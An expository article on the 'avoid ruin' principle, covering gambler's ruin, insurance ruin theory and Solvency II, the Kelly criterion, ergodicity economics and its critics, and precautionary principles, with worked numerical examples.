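# The "avoid ruin" principle in risk management and in arguments about transformative AI

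## What is ruin, and how did gamblers and insurers come to measure it?

The "avoid ruin" principle is that people should treat an irrecoverable loss differently from an ordinary one, however good the odds look. It grew out of the mathematics of gambling, insurance and investment. Writers on public policy later extended it to dangers to whole societies. There it overlaps with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. More recently, people have used it to argue for slowing, limiting or not building the most advanced artificial intelligence systems.

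Ruin is a loss after which a person, firm or species cannot continue or recover. An investor who loses 90% of a portfolio must grow what remains tenfold to recover, which is difficult but possible, whereas one who loses all of it has nothing left to grow. Mathematicians model ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process cannot leave once it has entered. A gambler reaches this barrier when the money runs out, and an insurer reaches it when its assets no longer cover its debts.

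Whether a loss counts as ruin depends on whom one considers. A bankruptcy ends a firm, but its staff find other work and its customers find other suppliers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Such a loss would leave nobody unaffected who could start again. The AI debate concerns such risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

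The usual measure of a risky choice is its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces Blaise Pascal's reputation as the originator of the idea to his work in 1654. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens based the first printed book on probability on it in 1657. In the English version, *Libellus de Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae*, his opening example is a man who hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other and lets a friend choose. The choice is worth 5 shillings. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954 in English), reported "general agreement" on the rule among mathematicians before revising it. Expected value treats ruin as one more outcome to be weighted and averaged, and the dispute over the "avoid ruin" principle is about whether that is adequate.

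The "avoid ruin" principle can mean at least three things. The zero-tolerance version rules out every option that carries any chance of ruin. The probability-limit version requires the chance of ruin to stay below a stated level. The finite-cost version treats ruin as a very large but finite loss, so a big enough benefit can outweigh a small enough chance of it. These three names are used here for convenience and are not standard terms in the wider literature.

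The three versions can lead to different decisions about the same project. Suppose a project brings a benefit of 5,000 units and carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. The zero-tolerance version rules it out. A probability limit of 1 in 100,000 allows it, and would allow it even if the benefit were only 5 units. Under the finite-cost version, the decision depends on how large a loss is assigned to ruin. If that loss is a billion units, the expected loss is 1,000, which is less than the benefit, so the project goes ahead. If it is ten billion, the expected loss is 10,000 and the project does not go ahead. An argument for one version can therefore have no bearing on the other two.

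### How small chances add up

Much of the intuitive force of the principle comes from repetition. Suppose that each exposure to some danger carries a probability p of ruin, and that the exposures are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the next. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p. The chance of surviving n of them in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of meeting ruin somewhere along the way is

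1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of ruin that looks negligible can become large when it is taken repeatedly. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each time, the total chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 times, roughly 50% after 6,900, and about 63% after 10,000. However small the risk is each time, if it never falls, the total approaches certainty as the number of repetitions grows.

The same pattern appears in Huygens's book, with a harmless event in place of ruin. He asked how many throws of a die a player needs for a good chance of at least one six. The chance is 11/36 for two throws, 91/216 for three and 671/1296 for four, the first figure above one half. For a double six with two dice, he found that 24 throws fall just short of an even chance and 25 just exceed it. He worked recursively, treating a second throw as mattering only if the first had failed, and a third only if the first two had. His series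 for a single die is the formula above with p equal to 1/6.

The formula rests on two assumptions that its users do not always check. One is that p stays constant. If a danger starts at 1 in 100 and halves at every later exposure, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many exposures follow. A society that learns quickly enough from each exposure can therefore keep taking risks without ruin becoming certain.

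The other assumption is that the risk on each occasion is independent of the rest. Suppose a forager is 99.99% sure that a species of mushroom is edible, and eats it daily for 10,000 days. The first meal will kill the forager if the species is deadly, and otherwise every meal is safe. The total risk is therefore 1 in 10,000, not the 63% that the accumulation formula gives, because the safety of every meal depends on the same fact about the mushroom. For a risk taken only once, n equals 1 and the formula gives p.

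### The gambler's ruin

Gamblers face a more complicated problem, since their distance from the barrier changes as they play. Pascal posed the first known version to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Two players throw three dice. One scores a point when the dice total 11, the other when they total 14. A new point cancels one of the opponent's points if the opponent has any, and otherwise adds to the scorer's own total. The first player to lead by twelve points wins, and the problem is to find each player's chance of winning.

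Huygens learned of the problem from Pierre de Carcavi, a friend of Fermat's in Paris who passed letters between the mathematicians. The letters in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009) show that in July 1656 he had already sent Carcavi his general theorem, under which p chances of winning b and q chances of winning c are worth (bp + cq)/(p + q), and had used it to work through several of Fermat's puzzles. Carcavi's reply contained Pascal's question. Huygens later printed it among the exercises at the end of his book, recast in the form textbooks still use: each player starts with 12 tokens, the loser of each point hands one to the winner, and the game ends when one player has none.

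Three dice can total 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, a ratio of 9 to 5. In a letter printed in the *Oeuvres complètes. Tome I. Correspondance 1638-1656*, Huygens gave the rule of raising each number in this ratio to the power of the number of points to play for. For 12 points, the odds are 9^12 to 5^12.

A modern derivation, which Pulskamp (2009) sets out in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*, takes only a few lines. Let u(n) be the weaker player's chance of winning the whole game when he holds n of the 24 tokens. After the next point he holds n + 1 tokens with probability 5/14 or n − 1 with probability 9/14, so

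u(n) = [5u(n + 1) + 9u(n − 1)] / 14

Every solution of this equation has the form a + b(9/5)^n. The barriers fix a and b. A player with no tokens has lost, so u(0) = 0, and a player with all 24 has won, so u(24) = 1. If each player starts with 12 tokens, the weaker player's chance of winning is about 1 in 1,158. The stronger player's advantage is less than 2 to 1 on each point but more than 1,100 to 1 over the match.

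The same method gives the general formula. A gambler starts with i units, stakes one unit at a time, wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, and stops on reaching either zero or a target of N units. When p and q differ, the chance of ruin is

[(q/p)^i − (q/p)^N] / [1 − (q/p)^N]

In a fair game, where p and q are both one half, the probability of ruin is 1 − i/N. If there is no upper limit, as when a gambler plays indefinitely against a casino with unlimited funds, ruin is certain in a fair or unfavourable game. In a favourable game, its probability is (q/p)^i.

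With a 55% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who starts with i units has a (0.45/0.55)^i probability of ruin, which is about 13% for 10 units and about 2% for 20. If the chance of winning falls to 51%, the gambler with 10 units goes broke two times in three, even though every bet has a positive expected value.

A gambler with a 55% chance of winning each bet can play forever and still survive with probability 87%, because the danger per bet does not stay constant as it does in the accumulation formula. Each net win moves the gambler further from ruin, so most of the risk comes early, when the gambler has little money. This protection lasts only while the stake stays at one unit, since raising the stake after every win brings ruin back within reach. The Kelly criterion sets the stake at the fraction of the gambler's wealth that maximises its long-run growth rate.

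### The insurer's reserve

In his doctoral thesis of 1903, the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg compared an insurance company to a gambler who takes in a steady income and pays out at random. He published mostly in Swedish and in a mathematical language of his own, and his work had little effect abroad until another Swede, Harald Cramér, reworked it in the 1930s. Actuaries now call the result the Cramér–Lundberg model.

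The company starts with a reserve u. Premiums flow in at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random moments, λ of them a year on average, each independent of the others. (The number of claims in any period then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution.) The size of each claim is also random, with mean μ. After t years the company's surplus is

U(t) = u + ct − (the sum of all claims up to time t)

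Ruin is the first moment at which U(t) drops below zero, and ψ(u) stands for the chance that this ever happens.

On average the company pays λμ a year in claims. If it charges a premium of exactly λμ, it is certain to be ruined eventually, whatever its reserve, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game must eventually go broke against an opponent with unlimited funds. The company therefore has to charge more. Actuaries write the premium as c = (1 + θ)λμ and call θ the safety loading. With a loading of 20%, the company collects 120 for every 100 it expects to pay.

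Lundberg's main result puts a ceiling on the chance of ruin:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

The adjustment coefficient, R, is a positive number that depends on the loading and on the distribution of claims. It solves the equation 1 + (1 + θ)μR = M(R), where M(R) is the average of e^(RX) over all possible claim sizes X.

The bound holds because R is chosen to keep the average of e^(−RU(t)) constant over time. This quantity starts at e^(−Ru), which is small if the reserve is large. At the moment of ruin the surplus is negative, so the quantity exceeds 1. Since it is never negative and averages e^(−Ru), the probability that it exceeds 1 is at most e^(−Ru). The gambler's formula has the same structure, because (q/p)^i is also exponential in the starting purse.

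When claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small claims are common and large ones steadily rarer, the chance of ruin has an exact form:

ψ(u) = [1/(1 + θ)] × e^(−θu/((1 + θ)μ))

If an insurer's average claim is 1, its loading is 20% and its reserve is 20, enough to pay twenty average claims, its chance of ever being ruined is about 3%. Lundberg's upper bound is 3.6%. Other combinations of loading and reserve show how the two safeguards work together.

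| Reserve (in average claims) | Loading 10% | Loading 20% | Loading 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 37% | 16% | 8% |
| 20 | 15% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.008% |

An insurer in this model can reduce its chance of ruin fairly cheaply. At a 20% loading, each additional reserve of a little over four units halves that chance. No finite reserve brings it to zero, because an exponential distribution allows a claim of any size.

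How much extra reserve an insurer needs to reduce its chance of ruin depends on the claims. If very large claims are common enough, as they can be with earthquakes or liability suits, the average of e^(RX) is infinite for every positive R, so the equation has no positive solution and the exponential bound no longer applies. When the frequency of claims falls off as a power of their size, doubling the reserve divides the chance of ruin by a roughly constant factor, whereas it squares Lundberg's bound. An insurer that wrongly assumed very large claims were rare enough for the bound to hold would keep far too small a reserve. The model also lets the surplus grow without limit, but real companies pay profits out to their owners, and a company that always keeps its surplus under a fixed ceiling is certain to be ruined eventually. For such a company, a limit on the lifetime chance of ruin makes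 little sense, but a limit on the chance in any one year still does.

### Safety first, and one year in two hundred

In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a similar rule for investors, which he called "safety first". The investor sets a disaster level d, the lowest return he can accept, and picks the portfolio whose return is least likely to fall below it. If he knows only the mean m and the standard deviation s (a measure of how widely returns scatter), he can't calculate that probability exactly. But for any portfolio whose mean is above d, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability is at most s²/(m − d)². Choosing the portfolio with the highest value of (m − d)/s minimizes this bound.

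Suppose the disaster level is a loss of 10%. Portfolio A has a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Portfolio B has a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, which gives a ratio of 1.2. Roy's investor chooses A and gives up the higher return. Chebyshev's inequality shows only that A's chance of disaster is at most about 44%, while under a bell-shaped distribution it would be about 7%. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (2000) notes that applied work on safety first has tended to rely on the Chebyshev bound. The paper instead models extreme losses directly, because returns are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur more often than under a bell curve.

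Taken literally, Roy's rule is closer to zero tolerance than most investors would like. If a risk-free asset pays more than d, it has no chance of disaster, so the rule ranks it above every risky portfolio, whatever the expected return. The 2000 paper describes a more usable form, in which the investor maximises expected return subject to a constraint on downside risk. This constraint is a probability limit, and once the portfolio meets it, the investor doesn't give up any more return for extra safety.

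European insurance law has the same form. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known as Solvency II, requires insurers to hold enough capital that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases". The directive's preamble, which contains this target, also expresses it as a probability of at least 99.5% that the insurer can meet its obligations over the next twelve months. Under Article 101, as given in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, the required capital must equal the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's own funds at a 99.5% confidence level over one year. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a firm will exceed only with a stated probability. An insurer with a 0.5% chance of losing more than €300 million in a year must hold €300 million.

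The calculation must cover underwriting, market, credit and operational risks, but it excludes risks to reputation and those arising from strategic decisions. It also takes no account of how large the losses would be in the worst half per cent of cases. Two insurers can have the same capital requirement even if one would miss its obligations by a million euros in a bad year and the other by ten billion. Any rule that limits only the probability of ruin leaves out the size of the shortfall.

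Under this standard, an insurer that held exactly the required capital every year would face about an 18% chance of ruin over forty years and 63% over two hundred, assuming the years were independent. But the directive also makes insurers recalculate the requirement at least once a year and monitor it continuously. It sets a second, lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement, and the European Union prescribes a "ladder of intervention" by supervisors when an insurer's capital falls between the two. An insurer that falls below the minimum and cannot quickly restore its funds loses its licence. Supervisors can therefore step in while the insurer still has assets to pay its policyholders.

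The directive also lets supervisors give an insurer more time to rebuild its capital when financial markets fall exceptionally. A rigid deadline could force many insurers to sell investments at once, which would deepen the fall that had put them in trouble.

None of this eliminates the chance of ruin. The directive refers to giving policyholders "reasonable assurance", and to offer more than that, an insurer would have to hold more capital, which customers would pay for through higher premiums or owners through lower profits. To bring the chance of ruin to zero, it would have to stop selling insurance, and its customers would then carry the risks themselves. Insurers and their supervisors instead set a limit on the chance of ruin and keep it below that limit, which is the probability-limit version of the principle.

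A company can use Lundberg's theory to calculate how much reserve it needs for a 3% or a 0.5% chance of ruin, but not to decide which chance is acceptable. The recital that sets the European figure at 1 in 200 cites good risk management and existing industry practice, but contains no calculation showing that this level is better than 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The figure applies where estimates draw on years of claims data, a supervisor can intervene before a company reaches the barrier, and other insurers remain in business when one fails.

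## Why can a good bet, repeated, end in ruin?

A gambler can have the odds in his favour at every bet and still be almost certain to lose everything if he stakes too much each time. The study of this problem goes back to a game that Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus proposed in 1713. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) describes the rules. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if heads comes up on the first toss, $2 if it first comes up on the second, $4 on the third, and so on, doubling with each extra toss. Each possible outcome adds 50 cents to the expected value (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4 and so on), and the number of tosses has no upper limit, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who went by expected value alone would pay any price to play, yet few people will pay more than $10, a mismatch known as the St Petersburg paradox.

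The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer pointed out in 1728 that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the prize can't exceed $1 billion, the game's expected value drops to about $15. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli also proposed averaging the usefulness of money instead of the amount. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, so an extra dollar can count for less to a rich person. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to a person's wealth, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. By this rule, a player with $1,000 should pay at most about $6 for the St Petersburg game, and a millionaire about $11.

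The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a person who uses it to measure utility will refuse any bet that has any chance of leaving him with exactly nothing, however large the prize. Although Bernoulli's rule weighs gains against losses, for total loss it amounts to the zero-tolerance version of the principle. Cramer had proposed the square root of wealth, which gives zero wealth a utility of zero. Ruin is then a finite loss of utility, and a large enough prize can outweigh it.

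### How much to stake

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, arrived at the logarithm without any theory of how people value money. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), he imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the betting closes. The line is noisy and some of the messages are wrong, so the gambler has an advantage but can still lose. He has to decide how much of his money to bet each time.

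Suppose that he wins 60% of his bets and that they pay even money. If he stakes a fraction f of his wealth, a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Starting with V₀, after W wins and L losses he has

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Over many bets the share of wins settles near 60%, so the growth rate of his wealth per bet settles near

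G(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

G is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. He should stake 20% of his wealth each time, and his wealth will grow by about 2% a bet. For any even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with $1,000 and makes 100 of these bets. Typical wealth is the median, which half of such gamblers would match or beat.

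| Share of wealth staked each time | Average wealth after 100 bets | Typical wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7,200 | $4,500 |
| 20% | $50,500 | $7,500 |
| 40% | $2.2 million | $780 |
| 60% | $84 million | $0.21 |
| 100% | $83 billion | $0 |

Raising the stake always raises average wealth, but it raises typical wealth only up to a stake of 20%. At 40%, the typical gambler wins 60 bets out of 100 and still ends with slightly less than he started with. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* attributes the high average to a few extreme outcomes lucrative enough to outweigh all the others.

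Consider a gambler who stakes all his money on every bet, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it. His earlier winnings give him no protection because he stakes them too. After ten bets, he has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times his starting money, and otherwise he has nothing. The average over all outcomes is 6.2 times his starting money. Kelly granted that this strategy maximises expected wealth but called that "little comfort", since the gambler will go broke with probability one if he continues indefinitely.

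By contrast, the gambler who always bets 20% of his money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who always bets a different fixed share, and stay ahead. He also never goes broke if he can divide his money as finely as he likes, because he always keeps 80% of it.

### A losing game that never reaches zero

Staking too much can destroy a gambler's wealth even when no single bet can bankrupt him. The physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann made one such game well known in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). A player starts with $1 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin, staking all his wealth each time. Heads raises his wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%.

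Each round gains 5% on average. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer works through two rounds starting with $100. The player ends with $225 a quarter of the time, $90 half the time and $36 a quarter of the time. The average is $110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. About one player in seven is still ahead, and the luckiest of them hold nearly all the money.

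These players' wealth is non-ergodic, meaning that the average across many players at one time differs from what one player experiences over a long time. A large group could come close to earning the average if its members pooled their money after every round and shared it out again, because some members' gains would offset others' losses, but a player alone can't do this.

Non-ergodicity and ruin are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. In this game, the player's wealth shrinks but never reaches zero, since 60% of a positive sum is still positive, so he meets no absorbing barrier. Starting from $100, he would typically take about 175 rounds to fall to a single cent, and a long enough run of heads could restore his fortune at any point. He can also escape the decline by putting less into each round. If he puts in a quarter of his wealth, a head adds 12.5% to his total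 and a tail removes 10%, and his typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round.

Suppose heads instead always pays 50 cents and tails always costs 40 cents, whatever the player's wealth. His gain per round is now ergodic, meaning that its average over a long period settles at the expected value of 5 cents. By Peters and Gell-Mann's reasoning, expected value is a sound guide to this game. Yet a player who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at least a one-in-four chance of ruin, because two tails at the start leave him with 20 cents, too little to cover a third. The danger comes from the barrier at zero, as it did in the gambler's ruin problem with fixed stakes.

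The distinction matters for the "avoid ruin" principle because the two problems require different arguments. A gap between the average and the typical result is a reason to keep stakes small or share risks with others. Of the two, only an absorbing barrier is a reason to treat one loss as different in kind from the rest, whether or not the average and typical results differ.

### Ergodicity economics and its critics

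Peters and his collaborators built on such examples to develop a wider programme they call ergodicity economics. They argue that economists went wrong by evaluating gambles as if a person could collect the average over parallel worlds, and that a rational person should maximise the growth of wealth over time. The best policy then depends on how wealth changes from one round to the next. It is to maximise expected gain if gains and losses add up, as with fixed stakes, and the expected logarithm of wealth if they multiply, as with reinvested stakes. On this account, the logarithm comes from how wealth grows and doesn't require Bernoulli's assumption about how people value money.

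*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), by Peters and Alexander Adamou, translates much of this into ordinary utility theory. A person who maximises growth behaves like someone with a linear utility function when changes in wealth are additive, and like someone with a logarithmic one when they are multiplicative. The disagreement is about whether growth is the right thing to maximise.

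In *Nature Physics* in 2019, Peters called the assumption of ergodicity in economics "a pernicious error". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and it can do so for one person making one decision, even if no one ever receives the average outcome. In their view, only Peters's own theory needs an assumption about ergodicity.

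They also offer a counterexample to the goal of maximizing the expected growth rate. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes, A or B. A divides his wealth by 1,000 every round, so he will end with a tiny fraction of a cent. Each round, B multiplies his wealth by ten with 99.99% probability and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. B gives him a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher expected growth rate, because B's rare loss is so extreme that it dominates the average logarithm of wealth.

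The example relies on the same feature of the logarithm that made Bernoulli's rule reject any bet that risks total loss. Going from a cent to a billionth of a cent makes no practical difference to anyone, but it greatly lowers the logarithm of wealth. A defender of Peters can correctly answer that three rounds are too few, and that a person who stayed with B for 50,000 rounds would almost certainly hit the disaster. But Doctor and colleagues note that they can construct such an example for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and more severe.

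Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard problem in which an investor divides his money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset's expected return exceeds the safe return by m and its returns have variance s², an investor who maximises growth puts a share m/s² of his wealth into it. Under expected utility theory, with a commonly used family of utility functions, the share is m/(γs²), where γ measures how averse he is to risk. The two shares are equal only when γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. If the risky asset's expected return is 5 percentage points above the safe return and its standard deviation is 20%, the growth-maximiser invests 125% of his wealth in it, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with a γ of 3 invests about 42%.

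Toda mainly argues that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science. His own formula weakens this argument, because, as he acknowledges, anyone can check whether investors hold the share m/s². His stronger objection is that the theory has been of little use for problems in which people earn, spend and save over a lifetime. People care about how much they can spend along the way as well as how fast their wealth grows.

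Meder and colleagues tested Peters's theory by giving volunteers about $150 and a long series of choices between even-chance gambles, once with additive changes in wealth and once with multiplicative ones. Their paper, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, reports that volunteers chose roughly as if they had linear utility in the additive game and logarithmic utility in the multiplicative one, as the theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the study, object that the analysis assumed that volunteers received the outcome of every round, when they received only a final sum based on ten rounds drawn at random. They add that multiplicative gambles are harder to judge, which could by itself make people more cautious. The experiment can't rule out that explanation.

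Neither side disputes that a player who repeatedly puts everything into the coin game will almost certainly end up poor. Expected utility theory has its own explanation of why he should decline to play. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a statistics blog post that sides with the economists, notes that many plays can take a person into a range of wealth where extra money has much less value.

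### Samuelson's objections

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics of the Kelly criterion but spent decades arguing against it as a general rule for investors. In Samuelson (1971), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, he argued that the Kelly strategy need not be best for people with other utility functions, even though a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up ahead in a long sequence. Later, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, reprinted in a 2011 collection, he conceded that someone who maximises the logarithm will very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he saw no reason to change those tastes. Maximising long-run growth is one preference among many, and a person who minds large losses more than the logarithm implies should stake less than the Kelly criterion recommends.

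William Ziemba, a finance scholar who favours Kelly strategies, grants most of this. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (2016), he reports a simulation of a sequence of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. He ran the sequence 1,000 times, starting with $1,000 each time. The Kelly bettor's median result was about $17,000, and 166 runs ended with more than 100 times the starting money. But 130 runs made no profit, and the worst ended with $18. A bettor who staked half the Kelly amount had a median result of about $8,000, but only 46 runs made no profit, and the worst ended with $145.

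The half-Kelly bettor has a γ of 2 in Toda's formula, so his smaller stake isn't a mistake. Other goals lead to stakes further from Kelly's. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* takes the even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning and scores each stake by its growth rate divided by the variability of that growth. The best stake by this measure is zero. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the Kelly bettor's wait to pull ahead can be very long in risky ventures, though a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low.

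Samuelson also objected to the belief that repetition makes a bad bet good. He once offered some lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. This counteroffer sounds sensible, since over 100 tosses he would expect to win $5,000 and would have less than a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing money overall. Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that the two answers were inconsistent.

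His proof works backwards from the last toss. Suppose a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the sequence. When only one toss remains, he would refuse it if he could. Two tosses are therefore no better for him than one, which he also refuses. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of tosses. The colleague had considered only the probability of losing, not the size of the possible loss, which had grown from $100 to $10,000.

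The condition about every level of wealth is demanding. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse Samuelson's bet only if he had $200 or less. Samuelson warned against applying the theorem to people who would accept the bet once they were richer, and Ross (1999) shows that accepting a long sequence of good bets is often consistent with expected utility. The theorem still disproves the general claim that enough repetitions will make any favourable bet acceptable. Samuelson advised his colleague to ask for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which spreads the original risk over many tosses. Insurers similarly reduce the risk to each owner by dividing it among more people.

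### Double or nothing with the Earth

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian. He said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means judging choices only by the expected value of social welfare.

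Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried answered "With one caveat": the second Earth would have to be out of reach of the first, since otherwise people might have settled it anyway and the value would not double. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

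FTX collapsed that November. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan, sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud, described him as a man willing to flip a coin for the continued existence of life on earth. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) set the remark beside the passage from the interview. The fraud was the misuse of customers' money, so the case doesn't test Bankman-Fried's view about gambling with the Earth.

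One round has an expected value of 1.02 Earths. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is 1 in 840. After 100 rounds the expected value is 7.2 Earths and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10^30.

A person who goes by expected value would accept any of these plans, but he can't decide when to stop. Stopping after 101 rounds has a higher expected value than stopping after 100, and 102 is better than 101, so no stopping point is best. If he responds by never stopping, he destroys everything with probability one, which is the worst result by his own standard, even though each extra round looked like an improvement by that same standard.

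Under logarithmic utility, the first round is not worth playing, because total loss counts as infinitely bad. The round may still not be worth playing if the loss is only finitely bad. If no Earths have a value of 0 and one Earth has a value of 1, the first round is worth playing only if the second Earth would be worth at least 96% as much as the first. Bankman-Fried's caveat about whether a second Earth doubles the value is therefore decisive, since valuing the second Earth 5% below the first reverses the answer. A limit on the probability of ruin also rules out the first round unless the limit is 49% or higher.

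Under the Kelly criterion, the problem is the size of the stake. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the stake that maximises long-run growth is 2% of wealth, which yields growth of about 0.02% a round. Cowen's game allows only a stake of 100%, so a player who wants long-run growth should decline. Ergodicity economics leads to the same answer, because one civilisation living through the rounds in order never receives the average over all possible worlds.

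Samuelson's argument is a limited defence of Bankman-Fried. Someone who values two Earths at exactly twice the value of one can consistently accept near-certain extinction after 100 rounds. Telling him that he has neglected long-run growth doesn't refute him, because he never set out to maximise it. But Samuelson had little enthusiasm for such bets. In his 1963 paper he considered a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, and remarked that few people could accept it and that few of those who could would do so.

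### Where the mathematics applies

Kelly himself noted that his result holds only if the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary how much he bets. His example was a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. That man should maximise his expected gain on each bet, because losing one week doesn't reduce what he can bet the next. Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the choice between staking cautiously and staking everything depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune.

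The theorem therefore applies to long sequences of bets with reinvested stakes. In such a sequence, a gambler who always stakes too large a share of his wealth will almost surely lose most of it, and one who always stakes everything will almost surely lose it all, even when every bet has a positive expected value. How bad it is to lose everything is a separate judgement. The theorem also doesn't cover a gamble that someone takes only once, and Peters and Gell-Mann accept that their methods give little insight into such gambles.

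## How did avoiding ruin become a rule for whole societies?

European supervisors can hold an insurer's chance of ruin to 1 in 200 because insurers have years of claims data. The governments that wrote precaution into environmental agreements had no such record. They feared damage that scientists suspected but could not yet prove, and that might be permanent by the time proof arrived. The best-known text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective" steps to protect the environment.

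The Rio wording rules out one excuse for delay. It sets no threshold for how likely or how large a danger must be, and the term "cost-effective" lets governments weigh costs against benefits. The philosopher Rupert Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* quotes a similar sentence that ministers adopted at Bergen in 1990, without the "cost-effective" qualification. A 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed there that a threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.

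None of these texts is specifically about ruin. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. This is true of both a felled tree and an extinct species, so a rule about irreversible harm needs a further test to pick out the losses that deserve special treatment.

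### Local harm and systemic ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four other researchers combine precaution with the mathematics of ruin. They argue that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public unless its safety is nearly certain, and that the people proposing the action must establish its safety. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which opponents have to demonstrate harm.

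They call their rule "non-naive" because they reserve it for harm that can spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. If the harm would stay local, they recommend weighing costs against benefits, as in ordinary risk management.

They also ask what kind of probability distribution the harm follows. A distribution has thin tails when extreme values are too rare for any one of them to matter much to the total. Human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs more than ten average adults. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Past records are a fair guide to future harm when the tails are thin, because the harm builds up from many small events. They can mislead when the tails are fat, because one event can do more damage than all the others combined, and it may not have happened yet. Together,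 the two distinctions give four quadrants.

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but a calculated risk |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

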